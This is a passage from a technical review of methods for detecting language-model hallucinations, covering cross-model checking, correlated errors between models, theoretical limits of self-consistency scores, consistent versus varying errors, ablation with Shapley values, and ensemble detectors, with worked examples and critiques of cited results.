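| Qwen-7B | 72% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Llama-1B | 43% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 42% | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Gemma-270M answered 24% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing among four options, so the AUROC for its answers depends mainly on how well the checking model can answer the questions itself. However, for answers by the better models Llama-1B and Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B was a better checker than Qwen-7B, even though Qwen-7B is more accurate.

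On TriviaQA with supporting passages, the correlation with the difference in accuracy was 0.63. The paper's figures give a similar rank correlation without passages, 0.61. The method did badly when the two models were almost equally accurate. In all five pairs whose accuracies were within five percentage points, cross-model perplexity had a lower AUROC than the answering model's own entropy. With Mistral-7B answering from passages and Qwen-7B checking, its AUROC was 0.42, against 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana did not test a checking model that was less accurate than the answering model.

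### Errors that both models make

A verifier model will accept another model's error if both learned the same falsehood from similar training data. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if both are generally accurate. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

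Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two causes of such false agreement. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both would accept the same false claim in 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 2.5%, which is half of the better model's errors. The maximum is 5%.

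A common remedy is to choose a checking model from another family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models of 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using classifiers that read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal states. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a checker from a different family therefore helps less than choosing one with a lower error rate.

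With the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The test paired each claim with its opposite, so half of the claims were false. The share would be lower for a model that usually answers correctly.

These pairs can also reveal some shared errors without labels. If both models accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, both have made a mistake. The check misses errors when the models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

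Shared errors seem less common when models write their own answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. One explanation is that multiple-choice tests and true-or-false claims have few possible wrong answers, so models give the same one more often. However, this result covers only one pair of models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase.

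### Judges that favour familiar answers

The same paper found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Kadavath and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2022, in which models rated their own samples as more plausible than other text. Models of every size were also better at separating right from wrong answers when a smaller model had written them.

The effect of a judge's bias on a detector depends on how the detector uses the judge's scores. If the judge adds the same bonus to every answer from one model, the order of those answers doesn't change, so the AUROC for that model stays the same. At a fixed threshold, however, the detector misses more of that model's errors. Setting a separate threshold for each answering model would correct a uniform bonus, but not a preference for particular kinds of answer.

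Comparing answers by meaning does not require a verdict, which removes one source of favouritism. Cross-model perplexity reintroduces a preference for familiar wording, because the second model may assign a low probability to a correct answer that it would have phrased differently. Cross-model entropy is less sensitive to wording. On TriviaQA without passages, with OLMo-7B answering and Qwen-7B checking, entropy scored 0.85 and perplexity 0.67.

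### Checkers strong enough to answer

Agreement with Qwen-7B detected Llama-1B's errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.985. Qwen-7B solved 90% of the problems and Llama-1B solved 37%, so anyone who could run Qwen-7B on every problem would solve more of them by using its answers instead of Llama-1B's.

Reading an answer takes less computation than writing one, so a system can use cross-model perplexity to choose which questions to pass to the stronger model. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the difference in accuracy between the two models this recovers, averaged over every possible share of questions passed on. On MMLU, it recovered 80%, compared with 55% when the choice was based on the first model's own entropy. Choosing at random would recover 50%.

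A weaker second model can also help detect hallucinations. On TriviaQA, Xue and colleagues improved detection for Llama-3-70B by adding weaker models. When the second model was Llama-2-13B, calling it for only some of the questions worked better than calling it for all of them. Hamidieh and colleagues improved detection for Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA by comparing it with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, comparing models raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

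These results matter most for the best available models, which no stronger model can check. But a weaker model also disagrees with correct answers when it makes its own mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models that Hamidieh and colleagues tested on GSM8K, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

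## Theory of what repeated sampling cannot reveal, and tests of it

If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tomorrow, a language model trained before the move would still answer "Canberra" ten times out of ten. The answer would now be false, but the token probabilities, the semantic entropy of zero and every other score computed from the model's own outputs would stay the same.

### The argument from the model's own distribution

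A detector of this kind computes a risk score $s$ from the distribution of answers that the model gives to a question $q$:

$$s = f\bigl(p(\cdot \mid q)\bigr)$$

The model's weights fix this distribution. The state of the world determines which answers are true, but it does not appear in the formula. The score is therefore the same in a world where the answer is true and in one where it is false.

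The same problem arises when comparing two questions in the actual world. If a model answers "Canberra" ten times to the question about Australia's capital and "Charles Dickens" ten times to the question about Sergeant Cuff, both sets of answers have a semantic entropy of zero. A detector based on semantic entropy therefore assigns the same risk to a true belief and an equally firm false one.

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a related limit on the model itself. Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. An honest model reports the conclusion with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if the study exists, and declines to answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if it doesn't. A model that sees only the question behaves the same way in both cases, so it would have to meet both requirements at once. This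 is impossible when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, because the two probabilities would add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1.

Mason and Anand propose token entropy to get around the limits of checking text alone. It had a pooled AUROC of 0.757 in their tests, whereas the stated confidence of models from four families did worse than chance, at 0.28 to 0.36. But token entropy is also computed from the model's response to the question, so it too is identical in both of their cases. It helps only to the extent that wrong answers happen to contain less certain tokens.

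### What the argument assumes

The argument applies only to scores that use no information from outside the model. Retrieved text, second models and labelled examples all add outside information. For example, a classifier trained on a model's hidden states learns from the labels which internal patterns tend to accompany errors.

It also treats the prompt as fixed. Kim and colleagues test each question under a set of other prompts and decoding settings, and separate errors that at least one of them corrects from errors that persist under all of them. They note that enlarging the set can move an error from the second group to the first. Testing more wordings gives a better measure of how stable an answer is, but it would not reveal that the answer is out of date, for example because a country has moved its capital.

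Finally, the argument doesn't determine how many false beliefs are as firm as true ones. If most errors have more dispersion than correct answers, a detector can work well on average and still miss the firm errors. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, is a hard case. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) drew five answers to each question and found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for classifiers that use the model's internal states.

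Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conjecture that models lack the information to fully separate their true answers from their false ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold 52% of the correct ones. That loss of correct answers is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. The conjecture is unproven, but most of the published AUROCs they reviewed for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

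### A game of learning from true statements

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether an algorithm can learn to detect hallucinations from correct statements alone. They adapt E. Mark Gold's 1967 theory of language learning, in which a "language" is a set of statements. Here, a language contains every statement that is true in one possible world.

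The game has a learner and an adversary, who both know a list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ The adversary secretly picks one of them as the true language $K$, along with a set $G$ of statements that the model can produce. It reveals the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, but every member must eventually appear. At each step, the learner may check whether particular statements belong to particular candidates or to $G$. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that $G$ contains at least one statement outside $K$. The learner succeeds if, from some step on, every guess is right.

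In the paper's example, the statements are the positive whole numbers and $L_i$ contains the multiples of $i$. Suppose $K$ is the even numbers. A model that produces the multiples of 4 does not hallucinate, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector can succeed with this list of candidates. The smallest member of $L_i$ is $i$, so once $i$ has appeared, the smallest number seen so far identifies the language, and the learner can compare $G$ with that language.

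A different list of candidates does make detection impossible. Suppose the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, and the model produces every positive whole number. The adversary shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses that the model hallucinates, as it eventually must, because $K$ could be {1}. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner makes the same guess again, then 3, and so on. Every number eventually appears, so $K$ is the set of all positive whole numbers and the model never hallucinates, yet the learner has guessed infinitely often that it does.

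### Why detection is as hard as identification

The paper's main theorem is that a learner can detect hallucinations for a list of candidate languages if and only if it can identify the correct language $K$, meaning that it eventually settles on $K$. The proof shows how to turn a detection algorithm into an identification algorithm, and vice versa.

An identifier is easy to turn into a detector. The learner takes the identifier's current guess and checks a growing list of statements for any that belong to $G$ but not to the guessed language. Once the identifier has settled on $K$, any hallucination in $G$ will eventually appear in the list, and the learner will not flag any correct statement.

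For the other direction, the learner first discards every candidate language that lacks one of the statements shown so far. This eventually removes any language that is missing part of $K$, but never one that contains all of $K$ and some false statements, since true examples cannot contradict it. The learner therefore runs the hallucination detector on each remaining candidate as if it were the model's output, and the detector eventually flags those that contain false statements. The learner then chooses the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

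Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists of languages a learner can identify. Each language $L$ must have a finite "tell-tale" subset that the learner can find, and no other candidate containing that subset may lie strictly inside $L$. The number $i$ alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of $i$. In the impossible example, the set of all positive whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers fits inside one of the smaller candidates. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, a simple class that machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

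Producing true statements is easier than identifying or checking them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of infinite languages, an algorithm shown examples from an unknown language $K$ on the list can eventually produce only new members of $K$. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) contrasts this result with Gold's negative results on identifying the language. A generator can restrict its output to strings that are certain to belong to $K$, but a detector must judge whatever the model produces.

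Labeled false statements remove the obstacle. In a second version of the game, the adversary goes through every possible statement and marks each one true or false. The learner only has to check whether any statement marked false belongs to $G$. If the model can produce a falsehood, that falsehood eventually appears with its label, and the learner answers correctly from then on. If the model produces only truths, the learner never reports a hallucination. This method works for every countable list of candidates.

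### How far the theorem applies to real detectors

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the negative result stronger, because detection in practice should be harder than in the game. Some do favour the learner. It has unlimited computing power, its examples contain no mistakes, and every statement is clearly true or false. Others make the game harder than real detection, because the adversary can choose the worst possible world and a single falsehood among infinitely many truths counts as hallucination. A detector that fails by this standard could still be right about almost every answer a user sees.

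It might be more useful to ask whether the rate of falsehoods exceeds some limit, a question Karbasi and colleagues leave open. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) likewise study error rates, but for generators. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can achieve that rate but no lower one. Their results don't settle the question for detectors.

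The game also leaves out the information that dispersion-based detectors use. It has no prompts or repeated samples, and a statement either belongs to $G$ or does not, with no probability attached. Semantic entropy also doesn't learn from a collection of true statements. The theorem therefore does not apply to semantic entropy, and the simpler argument about the model's own distribution explains why the method can't detect false answers that the model gives consistently.

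The theorem is more relevant to a detector trained only on reliable text, which could learn too broad a definition of truth because its training includes no counterexamples. The theorem supports collecting labelled errors but does not estimate how many a detector needs, and its proof assumes that the detector eventually sees every false statement. Karbasi and colleagues describe expert labels as necessary, but they prove only that true examples alone are usually not enough. This leaves open whether other outside information, such as retrieved documents, could replace the labels.

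### False claims that follow other false claims

In a long answer, a model continues from text it has already written, including any mistakes. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that in answers containing both false and supported claims, Qwen3-8B made a false claim 50% of the time directly after another false claim and 29% of the time after a supported one.

The paper explains why a model's own uncertainty may miss such errors by comparing its probability for each possible token, $p_M$, with that of a stronger model, $p_O$:

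$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The averages are over tokens drawn from $p_M$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average disagreement between the models, and the variance measures how much the disagreement differs between tokens. Suppose the first model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the stronger model gives the same probabilities, both terms are zero. If it gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the squared KL divergence is 3.09 and the variance is 1.74. The first model's entropy is 0.33 in both cases.

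One component of the variance term, the variance of $\log p_M$, can be computed from the model itself, but the full value requires the stronger model. Chakrabarti therefore goes too far in arguing that detectors based on $p_M$ miss this term in particular because none of it can be computed from the model.

To test for this blindness, Chakrabarti had four Qwen3 models write long answers to prompts from LongFact++, which covers 401 topics. Claude, with access to web search, labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. For the detector, an NLI model judged whether each of 25 sampled answers to the same prompt entailed the claim, contradicted it or was neutral. The semantic entropy was the entropy over those three groups. The table compares the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly follow it.

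| Model | Mean entropy, first false claim | Mean entropy, following false claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the claims that followed, which were also nearly four times as common. This agrees with the prediction but does not show that detection got worse. The test scored only false claims, so AUROC can't be calculated from it. If the scores of true claims fall by the same amount later in an answer, the detector may separate true claims from false ones as well as before.

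A low score can also mean that the samples never mention the claim. Suppose a model invents a scientist and then a university post for them. The 25 other samples start from the original prompt and probably don't mention the post, in which case all are neutral and the entropy is zero. If five contradicted the claim and 20 were neutral, the entropy would be 0.50. The averages do not separate false claims that the samples repeat from false claims that they omit, and only the repeated ones are consistent errors.

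### Consistent and varying errors

*The Detectability Gap* compares consistent errors with varying ones and reports AUROCs. It tests four models on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA, whose questions are about people and things of varying popularity. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B write one token at a time, while LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are diffusion models, which refine a whole text step by step. Each model answered 200 to 1,050 questions per dataset, three times each.

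A question counts as an error if none of the model's three answers contains the correct one. The error is consistent if at least two of the answers match, judged by the words they share, and varying if all three differ. For example, LLaDA said all three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, but the reference answer is football. When asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the correct answer is Ennio Morricone.

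The first detector measures how often pairs of answers disagree. Its AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55 for consistent errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for varying ones, with both compared against the same correctly answered questions. Within each combination of model and dataset, the two AUROCs differed by 0.35 to 0.46.

### Why the raw gap is partly circular

The score and the definition of the two groups rely on the same agreement between answers. Three answers can agree in only three ways:

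| Answers | Share in the largest group | Pairs that disagree | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | 3/3 | 0 of 3 | Consistent |
| Two match | 2/3 | 2 of 3 | Consistent |
| None match | 1/3 | 3 of 3 | Varying |

Varying errors get the highest possible score by definition, and consistent errors do not. The correlation between the share in the largest group and the disagreement score was between −0.94 and −1.00. The paper therefore treats the raw gap as a description, not independent evidence.

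The same problem affects a result in *Too Consistent to Detect*, which calls an error consistent only if 15 samples and the model's most probable answer all have the same meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on these errors and 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors, across four models and two datasets. This definition pushes the entropy of consistent errors towards zero, so the AUROC on them can hardly exceed 0.5.

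Scores that do not measure agreement are a fairer test, and they also did worse on consistent errors than on other errors. The answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on consistent errors and 0.65 to 0.86 on other errors. A classifier trained on hidden states from the same dataset scored 0.75 to 0.86 and 0.86 to 0.96, respectively. The classifier's results suggest that consistent errors can still be detected, though less reliably than other errors.

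*The Detectability Gap* deals with the circularity by keeping the two groups but scoring them in two new ways, by the average difference in wording between whole responses and by the average cosine distance between their embeddings. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 for wording and between 0.08 and 0.26 for embeddings, but every 95% interval was above zero in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

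Both measures still use the responses that determined the groups. A further check avoided this by sampling 18 LLaDA responses to each of 50 questions per dataset, using nine to assign the groups and the other nine to compute the scores. The average gap in embedding distance was 0.29 on TriviaQA, 0.08 on HotpotQA and only 0.02 on PopQA. This check still measures dispersion, and errors with little dispersion in one set of samples will probably have little in another. The smaller gap is therefore good evidence that dispersion-based detectors handle consistent errors worse, but it provides little evidence about detectors that use other information.

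### How many errors are consistent

For LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, 59% to 77% of errors were consistent, depending on the dataset, compared with only 16% to 30% for Dream. The difference persisted on questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong. On 181 of these 347 questions, LLaDA's errors were consistent and Dream's varied, while the reverse was true on 17. For example, when asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, and Dream gave three different wrong answers.

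These shares depend on the test for whether two answers match. When the researchers required each answer to entail the other, the range fell to between 7% and 56%. Some of the answers counted as errors are refusals. In the paper's example of a consistent error by Llama, the model replies three times that it cannot determine which cathedral the question means. Repeated refusals were rare for LLaDA and Dream, at most 2.2% of the errors compared, but the paper gives no figure for Llama or Qwen.

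The mix of errors affects a detector's overall result. If $\pi$ is the share of errors that are consistent, and $A$ is the AUROC for each type, then:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \pi\,A_{\mathrm{consistent}} + (1-\pi)\,A_{\mathrm{varying}}$$

For LLaDA on TriviaQA, the disagreement score gives 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96 = 0.61. For Dream, it gives 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 0.88 = 0.77. If Dream made consistent errors as often as LLaDA, its result would fall to about 0.6, even though the detector would be no worse at finding either type of error.

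Larger models may have a higher share of consistent errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* counted consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as models grew, while consistent ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, dispersion will detect a shrinking share of errors.

Evidence from stronger models is mixed. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested six measures of agreement on five sampled answers. The best AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.81 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.65 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chauhan attributes the stronger models' lower scores to more consistent, high-probability errors. On PopQA, however, the stronger models scored higher, at 0.77 and 0.79 compared with 0.67 for Llama-3-8B. None of these models is recent, so the results may not hold for those in use in December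 2026.

### Traces from a single generation

*The Detectability Gap* looked for consistent errors without comparing samples, using the record that diffusion models leave of how they reached an answer. For each token of the answer, the researchers recorded when the model settled on it and how the model's confidence changed up to that point. They trained a simple classifier on these traces and tested it on questions it had not been trained on.

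The classifier's AUROC on consistent errors was 0.60 to 0.79, compared with 0.34 to 0.52 for disagreement between answers from the same two models. Average confidence alone performed at about chance level for LLaDA, with an AUROC of about 0.50, so the detail in the traces matters. Varying errors were still easier to detect than consistent ones in all six combinations of model and dataset. The difference was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA, but only on PopQA for Dream.

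The improvement looks smaller when compared with the embedding distance between whole responses, which scored 0.53 to 0.81 on the same consistent errors and beat the traces in five of the six combinations. The traces need one generation instead of three, but they require labelled answers for training.

Models that write one token at a time have hidden states instead of these traces. Chauhan tested whether the hidden states of Llama-3-8B helped on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable questions to which the model gave confident, invented answers 93% of the time. The best score based on its outputs had an AUROC of 0.59. A classifier trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.43 using the last layer and 0.63 using the eighth. The eighth-layer result is uncertain (95% interval 0.54 to 0.72) because the model responded correctly to only 36 of the 500 questions.

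## Ablation experiments on combined detectors

Semantic dispersion misses errors that a model makes consistently, an evidence check depends on finding the right passage, and a verifier may make the same mistakes as the first model. A detector that combines these signals could catch more kinds of error, but most of its performance might come from just one of them. Ablation experiments test this by removing a signal or input and measuring how performance changes.

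### Ways to credit a signal

Consider an invented detector with three signals. A and B are near-duplicates, such as two measures of how much sampled answers differ. C is distinct, such as a check against a retrieved passage. Training a separate detector on every combination gives these AUROCs:

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| A or B | 0.70 |
| C | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0.71 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.85 |
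| All three | 0.86 |

When each signal is tested alone, A and B each gain 0.20 over chance and C gains 0.25. These gains add up to 0.65, but the full detector gains only 0.36, partly because A and B rank most answers in the same order.

A leave-one-out test removes one signal at a time from the full detector. Suppose removing signal A or signal B alone lowers the detector's score by 0.01, because each can replace the other, while removing signal C lowers it by 0.15. Removing A and B together would lower the score by 0.11, so their small individual losses don't mean that both are useless. Researchers can measure this joint loss by removing a whole family of similar signals, although they must first decide which signals belong together.

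When signals are added one at a time, the gain from each depends on the order. In the order A, B, C, the gains are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.15. If B comes before A, the gain is 0.20 for B and 0.01 for A.

Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging a signal's gain over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. For signal $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ signals:

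$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the AUROC of a detector trained on the signals in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those signals come before $i$. Over the six orders in the example, A adds 0.20 twice, 0.10 once and 0.01 three times, an average of 0.088. C adds 0.25 twice and 0.15 four times, an average of 0.183.

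| Design | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each signal alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Leave one out | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Added in the order A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.183 |

The Shapley values add up to the full gain of 0.36, but a signal's value is not the amount lost by removing it. Dropping A reduces the gain by 0.01, although A's Shapley value is 0.088. The values also depend on which other signals the detector has, and without B, A's value would be 0.15. An exact calculation needs a result for each of the $2^n$ subsets, which is eight for three signals but more than two billion for 31. With many features, researchers have to group them or sample some of the orders.

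### Refitting and margins of error

Training fits a detector's weights to its signals, so a researcher who removes a signal should retrain the detector. Suppose the full detector in the example relies almost entirely on A and C. Removing A without retraining leaves little more than C, and AUROC falls to about 0.75. A retrained detector would use B instead of A and reach 0.85. Without retraining, the test measures how much one set of weights depends on A, not how much information A adds to the other signals.

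Small differences also need margins of error. With 150 wrong and 150 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of about 0.04, so a drop of 0.01 could easily be chance. A confidence interval for the difference between two detectors is more useful. It is also usually narrower, because both detectors score the same answers and an unusually hard test set lowers both results. Repeating the training with several random seeds or data splits shows how much of the difference comes from training.

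### Ensembles compared with their best member

Two studies from CVS Health, an American healthcare company, compare a combined detector, or ensemble, with its best single signal. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, first convert each signal to a confidence between 0 and 1. Semantic entropy becomes $1 - \mathrm{SE}/\log(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of extra answers. With 15 extra answers, an entropy of 1.03 gives a confidence of 0.63. A verifier's replies of "Correct", "I am not sure" and "Incorrect" count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The ensemble is a weighted average of the $K$ confidences:

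$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \hat{s}_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

A search chooses the weights that give the highest AUROC on answers already marked right or wrong.

The verifiers added little in the experiments with Gemini 1.0 Pro. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best dispersion score had an AUROC of 0.88, while the best verifier had 0.51. The verifiers were Gemini itself and GPT-3.5. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer models might judge better.

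An expanded version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* tested the ensemble on four models and six benchmarks. The ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of 24 comparisons and a higher F1 in 16. It can give all its weight to one score, so it can always match its best member on the answers used for tuning. It can still do worse than that member on new answers if the weights overfit the tuning data.

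The second study, *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, August 2026), had a higher success rate. ("UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification.) The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models answered short questions, wrote Python programs, and wrote longer texts about rivers and edible mushrooms, which the detectors scored claim by claim. The signals included dispersion over ten samples, token likelihood, stated confidence and P(True). For each dataset, the researchers trained ensembles on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 25 random splits.

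The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 combinations of model and dataset. Over the 20 combinations with short answers, the average gain was 0.03, and on code it was 0.01 to 0.02. Picking the best single score from the test results, which nobody would have in practice, favours the single score, but the comparison also favours the ensemble by using the best of four ways of combining the signals.

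The four ways of combining scores were a weighted average, logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting, the last two built from decision trees. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression because it does well on every type of task and its performance often levels off after 100 to 200 labelled answers. But in the 2025 experiments it did worse than most of the single scores it combined, so the recommendation may not hold for other sets of signals.

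The researchers also trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another from the same field, such as a second set of mathematics problems. These ensembles beat the best single score in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and lost in three. Their AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of ensembles trained on answers from the test dataset. The researchers did not test transfer from mathematics to factual questions or from one model's answers to another's, where the best weights could differ more.

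Multiple testing is a way to combine scores without fitting weights to labelled errors. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, collect a calibration set $C$ of questions that the model answers correctly. For each score $j$, they compute how unusual a new question's value $t^j$ would be in that set:

$$q_j = \frac{1 + |\{i : s_i^j \ge t^j\}|}{1 + |C|}$$

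Here $s_i^j$ is the value of score $j$ for calibration question $i$. If 19 of 1,000 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, $q_j$ is 0.020. The method sorts the results for all $K$ scores from smallest to largest and flags the question if any $j$-th smallest value is at or below this limit:

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

The target false-positive rate is $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ allows for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\epsilon$ close to zero, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.20 and 0.40 trigger a flag because the second smallest is below 0.024. Two moderately unusual scores can therefore trigger a flag together when neither would do so if the other scores looked normal.

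With a large enough calibration set, the formula keeps the false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ with high probability. The experiments do not test this guarantee directly, because the researchers chose the first factor to give a false-positive rate of 10% in practice.

One study combined four dispersion scores for Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite on CoQA and TriviaQA. The combination had the highest AUROC in six of the eight settings, by 0.005 to 0.015, but scored below the best single score in both Mistral settings. At a 10% false-positive rate, it caught the most hallucinations in only three settings. Its main benefit is protection against a bad choice of score. Word overlap between samples was the best single score for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA. With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, word overlap caught 30% of hallucinations, compared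 with 86% for the combination.

These AUROCs, which reach 0.97, partly reflect how the questions were labelled. A question counts as correctly answered only if at least 18 of 20 samples resemble the reference answer. If a model splits its answers evenly between two cities, at least half are wrong, so the question should count as a hallucination even if the user saw the correct city. Dispersion therefore helps determine the labels that the dispersion scores are used to predict.

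The paper's ablation increases the calibration set from 1,000 to 3,000 questions but removes none of the four scores, so it can't show whether any of them is redundant. Redundancy is plausible because all four measure disagreement between the same samples. In the published version, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026) add more models and datasets and report that multiple testing has a higher average AUROC than simple averaging or majority voting.

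### Ensembles without token probabilities

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, so it matters whether an ensemble can work without them. Chauhan and colleagues trained some ensembles on only black-box scores and others on only the six token-likelihood scores that need only one answer. They conclude that black-box ensembles are "nearly as effective" as full ones. The table gives the averages over their four models.

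| Dataset | Best single score, full access | Likelihood ensemble | Black-box ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath (mathematics) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| OpenR1 (mathematics) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DROP (reading) | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA (factual) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SimpleQA (factual) | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Their conclusion is reasonable for the factual questions, where the full ensemble beat the black-box ensemble by only 0.01 on average. On mathematics the gap was 0.05. Over all 20 combinations, the full ensemble beat the black-box one in 19, by an average of 0.03, which is about as much as it gained over the best single score. The black-box ensemble averaged 0.787, no better than the best single score available with full access (0.788).

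Chauhan and colleagues cite a black-box success rate of 19 out of 20 to support their conclusion. That figure compares the black-box ensemble with the best single black-box score, not with the full ensemble.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had both the largest gain from the full ensemble and the only loss. On OpenR1, the full ensemble scored 0.902 and the black-box ensemble 0.785. On HotpotQA, the full ensemble scored 0.822 and the black-box ensemble 0.857. Overfitting to the extra inputs could explain that loss, but the HotpotQA figures are also inconsistent in a way that overfitting cannot explain. The best single black-box score was 0.828, while the best single score of any kind was 0.818, even though the larger set includes all the black-box scores. Either one of these figures is wrong or the rows use different data, so the HotpotQA result is weak evidence that token probabilities can do harm.

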